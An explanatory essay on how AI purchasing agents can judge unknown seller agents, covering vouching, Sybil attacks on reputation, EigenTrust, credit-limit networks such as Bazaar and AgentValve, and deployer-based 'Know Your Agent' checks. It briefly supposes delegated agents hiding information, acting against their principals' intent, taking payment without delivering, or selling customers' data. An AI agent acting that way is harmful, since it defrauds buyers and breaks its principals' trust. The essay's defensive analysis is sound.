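# Should AI agents judge trading partners by their associations?

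## How an agent comes to trade with a stranger

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions on someone's behalf. Some agents now buy and sell, paying for data, computing power and the work of other agents, often without a person approving each purchase. In open markets, the agent on the other side of the deal may be a stranger. To decide whether to trust it, a buyer can look at its associations: who deployed it, who vouches for it and whom it has dealt with. Researchers and market designers disagree about how much weight to give these associations.

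Suppose a retailer's customer list is full of duplicates and misspelt addresses. The retailer uses an AI agent to buy services, and in an online directory this agent finds another agent, unknown to the retailer, that offers to clean the list for $40, paid in advance. The retailer's agent cannot inspect the seller's software. If it pays and sends the list, it may get back a clean list, a botched one or nothing, and in every case the seller will have received the customers' addresses.

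The retailer's agent can choose whether to deal with a stranger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand work to one another, lists four options: do the task alone, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities are fully known, hire an outside agent that has already earned trust, or hire a new one. The options differ in cost and degree of confidence. The agent hires the stranger when the stranger is cheaper or better by enough to justify the added risk.

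### The parties behind an agent

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here the retailer. The deployer configures the agent and puts it into operation. This could be the retailer's own staff or a software company that runs purchasing agents for hundreds of shops. The developer trained the underlying model and is probably neither of these. For the retailer, the counterpart is the seller's agent, which has its own principal, deployer and developer.

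These roles matter most when a deal goes wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. Any repayment to the retailer will therefore have to come from a person or a company.

An association is a link from the counterpart to another party through deployment, vouching or past dealings. The seller's agent might carry a signed statement that a known data company deployed it. It might have a voucher, a party that states that the agent is trustworthy or stakes something on it. Or public payment records might show that established firms have hired it. A voucher chooses whom to endorse, but on an open payment network anyone can create a past dealing with a seller by sending it a few cents.

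### What the buyer cannot see

One thing the retailer does not know before the deal is how good the seller's work is. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. Suppose half of all data-cleaning agents do careful work, which is worth $44 to a buyer and costs $35 to produce, and the other half do sloppy work, which is worth $10 and costs $2. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $27. Careful sellers would lose money at that price, so they leave the market and only sloppy ones remain.

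The other problem, moral hazard, concerns conduct after the deal. Even a capable seller may skip the difficult records or sell the addresses to others once it has the $40. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the closely related principal-agent problem, in which the party that takes on a task has its own motives, withholds information and acts against the intention behind the request. They think most of today's AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change in economies where agents act for many people and firms whose objectives the other side does not know. The retailer has reason to worry about the person or firm the seller acts for, even if the seller's software is perfectly obedient.

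The retailer's agent can partly protect itself by sampling a few hundred rows of the cleaned list. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks with easily verified results need less trust in whoever does them. But the agent samples the list after paying, and the sample cannot show whether the seller kept the addresses. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until delivery, would solve the first problem, but agents do not always use it. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in agent-to-agent deals on one platform with neither escrow nor verification.

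An association can bear on both problems. If someone reliable vouches for the seller, that may be evidence that the seller is competent and honest. If whoever vouches for or deploys the seller has something to lose, they may also have a reason to keep the seller honest after the buyer has paid.

### How an association works as evidence

How much a voucher should reassure the retailer depends on how often honest sellers have one and how often frauds do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns those two rates into an answer. Take some invented numbers. Of all sellers, 5% are frauds. A certain voucher endorses 80% of the honest sellers and 20% of the frauds. Then, for a seller that the voucher endorses:

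P(fraud | vouched) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.010 / 0.770 ≈ 1.3%

At these rates, 50 of 1,000 sellers are frauds, and the voucher endorses 10 of them. It also endorses 760 of the 950 honest sellers. A buyer who picks at random from the 770 endorsed sellers meets a fraud about once in 77 deals, compared with once in 20 for a buyer who picks at random from all 1,000.

Suppose frauds can buy the voucher's endorsement as easily as honest sellers earn it. The voucher then endorses 40 of the 50 frauds along with 760 honest sellers, and the chance that an endorsed seller is a fraud returns to 5%. The endorsement looks the same as before, but it no longer helps the agent avoid fraud, because it was useful only while the voucher endorsed honest sellers at a higher rate than frauds. A voucher's fame or size matters only so far as it maintains that difference.

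Of the 230 sellers without an endorsement, 40 are frauds and 190 are honest, so the chance of fraud among them is about 17%. If a clean list is worth $44 to the retailer and a fraud delivers nothing, paying $40 makes sense only while the chance of fraud is below 9.1%. The retailer's agent should therefore hire an endorsed seller and turn away an unendorsed one, though more than four in five of those it turns away are honest. If no one in the market vouched for sellers, the chance of fraud would be 5% for any seller, and the agent would have hired any of them.

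Several vouchers are better than one only if they are independent. Under the same rates, three vouchers who judge separately would all endorse about 486 of the honest sellers and, on average, fewer than one of the frauds, so a seller endorsed by all three would have less than a 0.1% chance of being a fraud. But a fraud may supply its own vouchers through Sybil identities, which are many false identities that one party runs so that they appear independent. If every fraud had three Sybil vouchers that a buyer could not tell from real ones, the sellers with three endorsements would include all 50 frauds along with the 486 honest sellers. The chance of fraud among them would be 9.3%, which is higher than if the buyer picked a seller at random and just past the point where the retailer should decline.

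### The systems agents use to meet and pay

The retailer's agent can find the seller through A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google launched in April 2025. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it without a human go-between. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026 and, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, added signed cards, which let other agents check an agent's identity cryptographically. The signature shows who issued the card but not whether the issuer is honest. More than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the protocol's backers announced in August that it would move to the Agentic AI Foundation.

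That foundation also hosts MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to outside tools and data sources. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the complement of A2A. The retailer's agent might reach the customer database through MCP, and the seller might offer its cleaning service as an MCP tool. Reid and colleagues cite a March 2026 study of 177,000 such tools, and report that signs of AI authorship on MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, so a growing share of what an agent finds there is made by agents.

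The retailer's agent can pay through x402, a protocol Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When the agent requests the service, the seller's server replies with the web's "Payment Required" code and its terms. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. An intermediary called the facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and covers the network fee. The facilitator's job ends when the seller is paid, and it does not return funds.

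Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Over 87% were for less than 10 cents. No buyer can afford to audit the seller for a payment that small. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that for tasks below some level of complexity, negotiating and verifying cost more than the task is worth. A rating or an endorsement costs almost nothing to look up, which largely explains its appeal.

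The payment count greatly overstates how much strangers trade with one another. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. It classed 21.2% as fictitious, because the payer and the payee were the same wallet or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 63.8% moved within a cluster of linked wallets, which may be padding or the ordinary bookkeeping of a firm that holds money for many agents. The paper traced only $187,861 to a named service and estimated that independent trade was worth at most $20.3 million. In the directory that the retailer's agent would search, only 474 of the 910 advertised hosts still responded with a live request for payment.

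ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries, meant to let the retailer's agent look up the seller before paying. Its contracts have been live on Ethereum since January 2026. An identity registry lists agents, a reputation registry collects feedback about them, and a validation registry lets an agent request an independent check of its work. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, a figure that covers more than ERC-8004. It also cites measurements in which ERC-8004 feedback was very cheap to manipulate.

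Most companies are not trading this way yet. When Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026, they found agents used mainly for internal productivity and, under tight restrictions, for customer service. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' behalf. The data-cleaning deal, with an agent at each end and no contract between the firms, is at the limit of what companies do now.

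### Public reputation and private trust

Even with a perfect registry, the retailer would still have to decide whether to trade. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task at hand. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore fall short of the threshold for high-stakes work. The retailer's 9.1% limit is one such threshold, derived from the price of the job and the value of a clean list. A hospital that needed patient records cleaned would set a far stricter one for the same seller. This difference is also a reason against having all buyers apply a single trust score. Tomašev and colleagues also observe that an agent can build a fine record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, so reputation can mislead even when every entry is true.

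Reid and colleagues say that the source of trust depends on the setting. Inside one organisation, trust rests on provenance, meaning direct knowledge of the other agent. Where several organisations share a set of rules, it rests on mediation, in which a third party vouches for the agent. In the open, with no common authority, a buyer can rely on inference from the agent's behaviour over repeated dealings. The framework only loosely resembles the three kinds of association, because knowing the name of a stranger's deployer is a much weaker basis for trust than having deployed the agent oneself.

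Reid and colleagues put little faith in inference from behaviour, because it takes many interactions and a hostile counterpart can manipulate it, for instance by behaving well over small sums and then cheating on a large one. They advise organisations to assume that any counterpart in an open environment may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. This advice is sound for protecting a database, but it doesn't help the retailer's agent choose which of a thousand possibly adversarial sellers to hire.

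There are three competing views on how an agent should judge a seller it does not know. The first is that the agent should use associations as evidence but firmly limit the money it risks through each one, as credit networks do by giving every link a capacity. The second is that it should judge the accountable party behind the software, usually the deployer, which a court can reach and which cannot change its name as easily as an agent can. The third is that it should judge the seller's own record of work and guarantees such as a stake, which is money the seller deposits in advance and forfeits if someone shows that it misbehaved.

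## The case for webs of trust and credit limits

A buyer who counts endorsements cannot tell three independent endorsers from three accounts that one fraudster controls. People who want agents to use associations within firm limits answer that the buyer should trace endorsements instead of counting them, and give weight to one only if a chain of endorsements connects the buyer to whoever made it. A web of trust is a network in which participants vouch for one another and judge strangers through such chains.

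### Vouching for keys

The best-known web of trust grew up around PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Each PGP user has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key, which decrypts them. An impostor can publish a key under someone else's name, so users sign one another's keys. If Alice meets Bob and confirms that a key is his, she signs it. Carol, who has never met Bob, can accept his key if she already has Alice's and trusts Alice to check carefully. GnuPG, a free program that works the same way, by default accepts a key signed by one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people.

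Each user chooses which signers to trust, so no central authority has to approve anyone. But Alice's signature certifies only that Bob holds the key, and it would be just as accurate if Bob were a swindler. Such a signature could confirm to the retailer that the seller's agent belongs to a certain data company, but it would not show whether the company does good work or keeps customers' addresses private.

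### Vouching for conduct

In 2003 Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina extended chains of trust from verifying identity to judging conduct in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They studied file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers and often received decoys. Their central assumption was that a peer (a computer on the network) that provides good files is also likely to rate other peers honestly.

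EigenTrust starts from each peer's own experience. Peer i counts its good downloads from peer j and subtracts the bad ones to get a local score, s(i,j). It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total:

c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i,k), 0)

Suppose a peer has had eight good downloads and two bad ones from X, two good ones from Y, and one good and three bad from Z. The local scores are 6, 2 and −2, and the normalised scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Normalised scores always sum to 1, so every peer has exactly one unit of trust to give out. A malicious peer can give all of it to an accomplice but cannot create more by reporting a million perfect downloads. One drawback is that Z, which cheated, gets the same zero as a peer the rater has never met.

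Each peer then averages the ratings given by the peers it trusts, weighting them by how much it trusts each one. It does the same with the ratings given by their contacts, and so on. After enough rounds, all peers arrive at the same scores, in which a rating counts for more if the rater has a high score. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages on the same principle.

Malicious peers could exploit simple averaging by rating only one another, because any trust that reached their ring would never leave it. EigenTrust therefore makes every peer give a fixed fraction of its trust, a, to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders:

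new t(j) = (1 − a) × Σᵢ c(i,j) × t(i) + a × p(j)

Here t(j) is the score of peer j, and the scores add up to 1. The term p(j) is an equal share for each pre-trusted peer and zero for every other peer. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

The formula limits how much trust a ring can gain. Let L be the share of all trust that honest peers' ratings direct to the ring in each round. If the ring's members rate only one another, their combined score settles at (1 − a)L/a. With a at 0.1 and L at 1%, the ring holds 9% of all trust, regardless of its size. If no honest peer rates any member highly, L and the ring's score are both zero. Without pre-trusted peers, the ring would eventually hold all the trust, even if L were small.

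Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which 40% of peers formed such a ring. About 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose sources at random, compared with about 10% when they used EigenTrust, and most of those 10% came from honest users' mistakes. A ring did better when some of its members shared only good files, earned high scores and passed their trust to accomplices that shared only fakes. This ring needed about 400 good uploads for 5,000 fake downloads, while one whose members each mixed good and fake files needed more than 1,000. The strategy works because peers that share good files can still give dishonest ratings.

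### Why one public score is not enough

EigenTrust computes a single score for each peer that everyone uses. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score of this kind can resist Sybil identities. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so two participants who swapped places in the network would also swap scores.

The reason is that an attacker can create enough Sybils to copy the entire network, including its links. One of the Sybils then has the same position in the copy as the most trusted participant has in the original. A formula that uses only the pattern of links must give both the same score, and the attacker can trade under that Sybil's name. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric ranking is safe even if the attacker can add only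 one identity.

The theorem does not apply to EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers, because the formula treats those peers differently from everyone else. An attacker can still manipulate it, though. Suppose honest peers direct a small amount of trust, L, to an attacker with one identity. With a at 0.1, the attacker's score is 0.9L. If it adds a single Sybil and the two rate only each other, its own score rises to about 4.7L. Kamvar and colleagues also reserve 10% of downloads for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers can get started. They acknowledge that an attacker with thousands of fresh identities could take over that share, and they propose making identities harder to create.

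Some asymmetric scores do resist Sybils. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) also credit this result to Cheng and Friedman in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. The retailer's agent can compute such a score by measuring trust only along paths that begin with itself. Even if an attacker copies the network, the agent knows which participant it is, so the copy has no effect on the score unless a link joins it to the original.

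One measure of this type is maximum flow. The agent treats every link as a pipe with a fixed capacity and works out the most that could flow from itself to the seller. According to Loiseau, Sybils cannot increase the flow to an attacker but may still improve the attacker's rank. For example, if a rival's flow runs through the attacker, the attacker can lower the rival's score by withdrawing its endorsement. The retailer's agent can therefore use maximum flow to decide how much to risk on a seller, but should be wary of using it to choose the top seller in a directory.

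### Credit limits and the smallest cut

A credit network is a web of trust in which every link has a limit on how much participants may risk through it. *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which participants pay with IOUs. Suppose a data company accepts up to $50 of a broker's IOUs, and the broker accepts up to $60 of a retailer's. The retailer can buy a $40 job from the data company even though neither knows the other. The retailer gives the broker a $40 IOU, and the broker gives the data company its own $40 IOU. The data company will now accept only $10 more of the broker's IOUs, and the broker only $20 more of the retailer's. The broker can also now pay the retailer by handing back the retailer's IOU.

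If the retailer disappears without honouring its debt, the broker bears the loss, because the broker chose to accept the retailer's IOU. Dandekar and colleagues consider this fair, as nobody pays for another participant's poor judgement. In their example, the links protect sellers from buyers who don't pay. But the retailer worries about a seller that takes the money and delivers nothing, so a marketplace needs links that run the other way, from buyers towards sellers. The same argument for the bound on losses applies in both cases.

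The links between all honest participants and every identity the attacker controls form a cut, a set of links that separates one part of a network from another. Any payment from an honest buyer to the attacker must cross one of these links and use up some of its capacity, so the payments together cannot exceed the links' total capacity.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two links, each with a capacity of $10, that lead from honest agents into an attacker's region. The attacker's identities claim to trust one another for $1,000. Suppose a buyer pays one of them $15, sending $10 over one link and $5 over the other. Other buyers can then pay the region's identities only $5 more before all payments fail, so the honest agents can lose no more than $20 in total. Adding ten thousand identities with links of $1,000 would not help the attacker, because all the money must pass through the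 two $10 links. The attacker can raise the limit only by getting an honest agent to increase a link's capacity or open a new link.

A particular buyer may risk much less than $20. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most that can flow between two points equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate them. If the retailer's links total $8, it can lose at most $8, wherever the attacker is.

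The same theorem limits the damage from other agents' carelessness. Suppose one reckless agent opens a link of $5,000 to the attacker. The bound for the whole network rises from $20 to $5,020. But if everyone else's links to the reckless agent total $50, the others can lose at most $70 between them, and the rest of the risk falls on the reckless agent. A buyer can therefore know the most it can lose without knowing who is honest or which accounts belong to the same fraud. This is the strongest argument for credit limits, since a system that counts endorsements has to get those judgements right.

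### Whether honest payments get through

Credit limits that blocked most honest trade would be useless, even if they were safe. Dandekar and colleagues studied how often payments fail once a credit network has been running for a long time. In their model, each pair of linked participants shares a fixed amount of credit, c, which shifts back and forth as they pay each other. At each step, a random participant tries to pay another a single unit.

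How often payments fail depends on how well connected the network is. If all n participants have links to one another, the chance of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/(nc), so doubling the number of participants roughly halves it. If the participants form a line, the chance of success shrinks in proportion to c/n², so almost every payment fails in a long line. In well-connected networks, payments fail about as often as they would with a single central currency. In simulations of random networks, more than 90% of payments succeeded with fairly few links and little credit. The path a payment took did not affect which later payments could go through.

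These results assume that any two participants pay each other equally often, which shoppers and shops don't do. A retailer that only bought would use up the credit others had extended to it and then be unable to pay. The model also takes the credit limits as given and leaves out strategic behaviour.

### Bazaar and online marketplaces

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applies the cut argument to marketplaces such as eBay, where one seller had created 260 accounts, faked positive feedback and stolen more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. It derives credit limits from past trade instead of asking users to set them, so a buyer and a seller who have completed sales of $5 and $10 have a link with a $15 limit. Before a new sale, the marketplace operator computes the maximum flow from buyer to seller and flags the sale if the price exceeds it.

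If the sale goes ahead, Bazaar puts the capacity it relies on "on hold". For a $10 purchase, it might hold $2 on a path through one earlier trading partner and $8 on a path through another. This stops a seller from using the same good name to take payment from hundreds of buyers before the first complaint arrives. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

| Buyer's feedback | Capacity on hold | Direct link from buyer to seller |
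|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Grows by the price of the sale |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | Gains nothing |
| Negative | Disappears permanently | Gains nothing |

The defrauded buyer loses the money, while the intermediaries lose only capacity, which may block some of their later trades. They have less to lose than the broker who accepted the retailer's IOU, and so less reason to be careful.

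Post and colleagues show that under their system, Bazaar, frauds can steal no more than the total value of their successful trade with honest users, however many accounts they open. But that honest trade can itself be profitable. Suppose a data-cleaning agent does five $40 jobs properly, at a cost of $35 each. It makes a profit of $25 and gains $200 of capacity, which it can then use to take $200 for work it never does. Bazaar makes frauds spend time and effort on real work before they can steal, but they may not lose money on that work.

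In a simulation using 90 days of trade in five categories of eBay's British site, Bazaar would have flagged more than £164,000 of auctions that ended in negative feedback, and it rarely interfered with honest users. Users made about 8.9 million purchases in those categories at an average price of £14.12, so the flagged auctions were roughly 0.13% of the £125 million traded. This percentage doesn't show what proportion of fraud Bazaar would catch, because most trade was presumably honest and buyers also leave negative feedback for other reasons, such as parcels lost in the post.

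### AgentValve

Bazaar needs a marketplace operator that knows about every sale. AgentValve, a protocol that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, gives this role to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. AgentValve is meant for markets where agents can register freely and where, as with ERC-8004, feedback is easy to fake and a high score does not limit how much a buyer might lose.

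To pay the seller $40, the retailer's agent first needs a route of links with enough spare capacity. Searching a large network on a blockchain would be expensive, so a separate program, the pathfinder, does the search elsewhere. Anyone can run a pathfinder, and it need not be trusted, because the contract checks every link of the proposed route. If the route is valid, the contract pays the seller and reserves $40 of capacity along the route in one indivisible step, so two buyers who pay at the same moment cannot use the same capacity. Feedback then releases or destroys the reserved capacity under the same rules as in Bazaar.

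The resulting guarantee is F(t) ≤ C(t). F(t) is the most that honest agents could lose at time t, counting payments still awaiting feedback and any further payments the network would allow. C(t) is the total capacity, reserved or not, of the links from honest agents to the attacker.

#### Malicious buyers

Reservation also lets dishonest buyers destroy honest agents' capacity by leaving negative feedback on good work. To limit this, AgentValve requires a buyer to pay an honest seller and leave positive feedback before it gets a link into the honest part of the network. It also caps the number of links in any path at a fixed value, Hmax.

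Suppose Hmax is 6. An attacker buys a $10 service from an honest seller and praises it, which creates a $10 link. It then sends another $10 to a different honest seller over that link and five more, and leaves negative feedback. Honest agents lose $10 of capacity on each of those five links, or $50. In general, an attacker can destroy at most Hmax − 1 times as much capacity as it has paid to honest agents.

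In this example the attacker has paid $20, so the ratio is only 2.5. The attacker does better to send the other payment to an accomplice, which destroys up to $40 of honest capacity for the original $10. It may also have got some use from the service it bought. Zhang and colleagues note that a refund returns the money without removing the link, so the bound doesn't show how much an attack costs.

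A buyer can also keep honest buyers from using capacity without leaving any feedback. It reserves the capacity, holds it until the deadline passes and it is released, then immediately reserves it again. Limits on the length and number of paths reduce this problem but do not solve it.

#### Trust roots

A new network has no past trades to base limits on, so AgentValve begins with a set of trust roots, agents that its designers assume are honest, and gives capacity to some of the links from these roots to other agents. A new seller can buy a link from a root by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A fraudulent seller that pays $40 for a $40 link can steal only $40 through it, so it gains nothing. Splitting the fee among a hundred identities does not help, because their links still add up to $40.

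#### Tests and costs

To test the exposure bound, Zhang and colleagues built a network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and marked five parts of it as hostile. They then attached up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each part. Potential losses stayed at the original bound. Under two simpler policies, which set spending limits by the number or value of positive reviews, potential losses grew in proportion to the number of Sybils, up to 10,000 times the bound. The researchers kept the links from honest agents to the attacker fixed, so the experiment confirms that the contract enforces the limit but does not measure how easily a real attacker could persuade honest agents to open more links.

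Many ordinary payments also failed in the network, which had 1,055 participants and 1,628 links with a median capacity of about $12. The researchers sampled 100 payments, none larger than that median, and 44 could not have gone through by any route. Fifty succeeded with paths of up to ten links, and 41 succeeded with fewer paths of up to six links. Longer paths let more payments through but also let a malicious buyer do more damage, up to nine times its payments with ten links and five times with six. In a much denser artificial network of 8,192 participants, nearly every payment succeeded with two paths of up to eight links each. Credit limits therefore suit a busy market much better than the sparse one that agents have now, where the retailer would probably struggle to find a route for $40.

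A payment over a single link costs between 4 and 21 cents in Ethereum fees, about three times as much as an ordinary transfer. Positive feedback adds about 1.5 to 7.5 cents. The contract saves up to 40.8% on payments by storing a short digital fingerprint of the route instead of the route itself. These fees hardly matter on a $40 job. But most x402 payments are for less than 10 cents, and the check would cost more than the purchase for many of them. Cheaper blockchains would help, and so would checking one larger allowance instead of each small payment.

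### Lending through sponsors

*Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (Estevez, 2026) proposes a stricter way to increase credit limits, designed for loans to borrowers who use pseudonyms and offer no collateral. Such borrowers could default and return under new names. A newcomer can therefore borrow only if an existing member sponsors it by giving up part of its own borrowing capacity. Every member has one sponsor, and each chain of sponsors leads back to a "seed" account with capacity of its own.

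Suppose a seed can borrow $100 and passes $40 of this capacity to Ann, who passes $15 of hers to Ben. The seed can now borrow $60, Ann $25 and Ben $15, which still adds up to $100. If Ben invents ten people and sponsors them, the group can still borrow only $15 in total, including Ben. If Ben borrows the $15 and defaults, Ann can never take back the capacity she gave him. The seed's delegation to Ann shrinks from $40 to $25, and the seed's own budget falls from $100 to $85. If Ann had earned credit by repaying earlier loans, the default would have used up that credit before it affected the seed.

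Members can earn more credit by repaying loans, but only slowly. On a loan with a 5% chance of default, the lender breaks even by charging about 5.3% interest, or $2.11 on $40. Estevez proves that if a repayment raises the borrower's credit by no more than this interest, nobody can profit by repaying one loan to default on a larger one. In Bazaar and AgentValve, a successful $40 sale adds $40 of capacity. A marketplace could adopt the stricter rule and let a seller's limit grow only by what the seller had paid in fees, but honest sellers would then take far longer to qualify for large jobs.

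The scheme is a mathematical design that has not been tried in practice. Estevez leaves open what happens if many borrowers default at once or if sponsors form a cartel.

### Setting the limits and choosing the roots

A cut caps honest participants' losses at the credit they have extended, so it protects them only if they extend credit prudently. Dandekar and colleagues leave the size of each limit to the participants. Bazaar and AgentValve set it automatically from positive feedback, which buyers often give before they know everything about the deal. The retailer's agent may receive a clean list, leave positive feedback and so add $40 to the seller's capacity. If the seller then sells the customers' addresses, the retailer may find out months later or never. Its loss may also far exceed $40, because the limit applies to the payment, not to the harm the seller can do with the data.

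Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers losses at one moment, not over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. An attacker behind a $20 cut who got away with this every month would take $240 in a year. A longer deadline would catch more frauds but tie up honest buyers' capacity for longer.

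Someone also has to choose the roots. Kamvar and colleagues suggest a very small group, such as the network's designers, and warn that no root can belong to a malicious ring. Estevez calls the seed accounts the design's strongest assumption. AgentValve's guarantees also depend on honest roots, even though its designers want a market with no central operator. In AgentValve, a new buyer's first payment goes through a root, and the link from the buyer to that root has no limit. A dishonest root could steer new buyers to its accomplices. It could also raise the limits on its links to them by paying them, leaving positive feedback and taking the money back privately. Newcomers have no links of their own, so whoever controls the roots also influences which of them can trade at all.

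Some buyers can do without shared roots. PGP users start from people they have met, and the retailer could start from its bank, its software supplier and other firms it already deals with, and set a limit for each. It would then depend on its own judgement of those firms. An agent whose principal has no such relationships has to rely on roots that someone else has chosen.

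## The case for judging whoever deployed the agent

A retailer that has no trusted firms to trace endorsements from can still try to find out which company deployed the seller's agent. Payment networks and some AI governance researchers think this association should count more than any other. A dishonest agent can reappear under a new name, but customers can sue the company that deployed it, regulators can fine that company, and trading partners can remember it.

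Birch (2026) points out in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that every agent has a legal entity behind it, whose account pays for what the agent buys. A seller's agent likewise earns money for somebody. On a network like x402, though, the money may go to an anonymous wallet, so a buyer who wants to judge the company behind an agent must first find out which company it is.

### What a deployer stands to lose

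Cleaning the retailer's list properly costs $35, so an agent that takes the $40 and does nothing saves its deployer $35. If buyers judge agents only by their own names, and a new name costs a few cents, exposure costs the deployer almost nothing. Suppose instead that buyers judge the deployer, which earns $5 on each of 200 such jobs a month, and that exposure would cost it a year of that profit, or $12,000. Cheating on one job then pays only if the chance of exposure is below about 0.3%. Cheating on all 200 jobs in a month would save $7,000, but a fraud that large would be much harder to hide.

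The deployer can also do the most to prevent misconduct, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides which data the agent can reach. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance (the industry body behind passkeys), argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every agent needs durable proof of who deployed it. He adds that every action should be traceable to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority.

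Lawsuits are a weak threat when the sums are small. Few firms would sue over $40, let alone a 10-cent x402 payment, and the seller may be in another country. For purchases like these, the deployer mostly risks losing future business, and only if buyers hear of the fraud and connect it with the deployer's name.

### What one agent's conduct reveals about its siblings

Two agents from the same deployer may run on the same model with the same instructions and tools, whereas two employees of the same company share managers and training but each have their own character. If one agent sells customers' addresses because its instructions allow it, the other probably will too.

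A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let p be the usual rate of misconduct, and let s be the chance that one agent's misconduct came from something all its siblings share. If a shared cause always produces the same misconduct, then:

P(sibling misbehaves | one agent misbehaved) = s + (1 − s) × p

If p and s are both 5%, as they might be for two employees, one person's dishonesty raises the estimate for a colleague only to about 10%. If p stays at 5% but s is 80%, as it might be for two copies of an agent, the estimate rises to 81%. These values of s are invented, and how often different agents fail together would have to be measured. The estimate should be much lower if the misconduct came from one customer's instructions, or from an attacker who hijacked a single agent.

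One agent's good conduct is also evidence about the same deployer's other agents, but weaker evidence than the number of deals suggests. A thousand clean jobs by identical agents test only one configuration. If that configuration fails on some rare kind of request, every copy has the same flaw, and the thousand jobs may never have exposed it. The deployer can also change the model or the instructions overnight, and the old record then describes software that is no longer in use.

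Buyers therefore need to know which configuration they are dealing with as well as whose it is. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, even a single chat session. Chan and colleagues compare this to aviation, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. An AI system's identifier could lead to its safety certifications, its history of incidents and a contact who can shut it down. They think identifiers are most warranted for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people.

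*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates identity binding, which ties an agent to a legal person, from certification, which concerns the agent's behaviour and properties. A reputable company can deploy a badly tested agent, so a buyer has reason to want both.

### How a "Know Your Agent" check works

Banks must verify who their customers are before opening accounts, a process called Know Your Customer. Know Your Agent, or KYA, applies the idea to software. The card networks built their versions for sellers, who need to tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. Fraud filters make this harder. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that they may flag a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, which is routine for an agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) sets out a sequence of checks for every consequential request,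 and the 2026 schemes cover different parts of that sequence.

#### The signed request

Before buying anything, an agent registers with a payment network, which publishes the agent's public key in a directory. The agent signs each request with the matching private key. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, checks these signatures for merchants that accept Visa's and Mastercard's agents. Cloudflare looks up the key, confirms that the signature has not expired, and rejects any request that reuses a recent one-time code, so a thief cannot copy a request and send it again. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Finally, Cloudflare rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the public key to check the signature against it.

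Websites used to identify bots by their internet addresses and the software names they gave, both of which are easy to fake. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), an agent identifies itself with a signature that is valid only for one merchant's site and one type of action, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere.

#### The operator

A valid signature shows that the sender holds a certain key. To learn who holds it, the merchant relies on the network that registered the agent. Visa keeps a directory of agents it has approved. According to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025), Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before allowing it to transact, then gives it payment tokens that make its transactions traceable.

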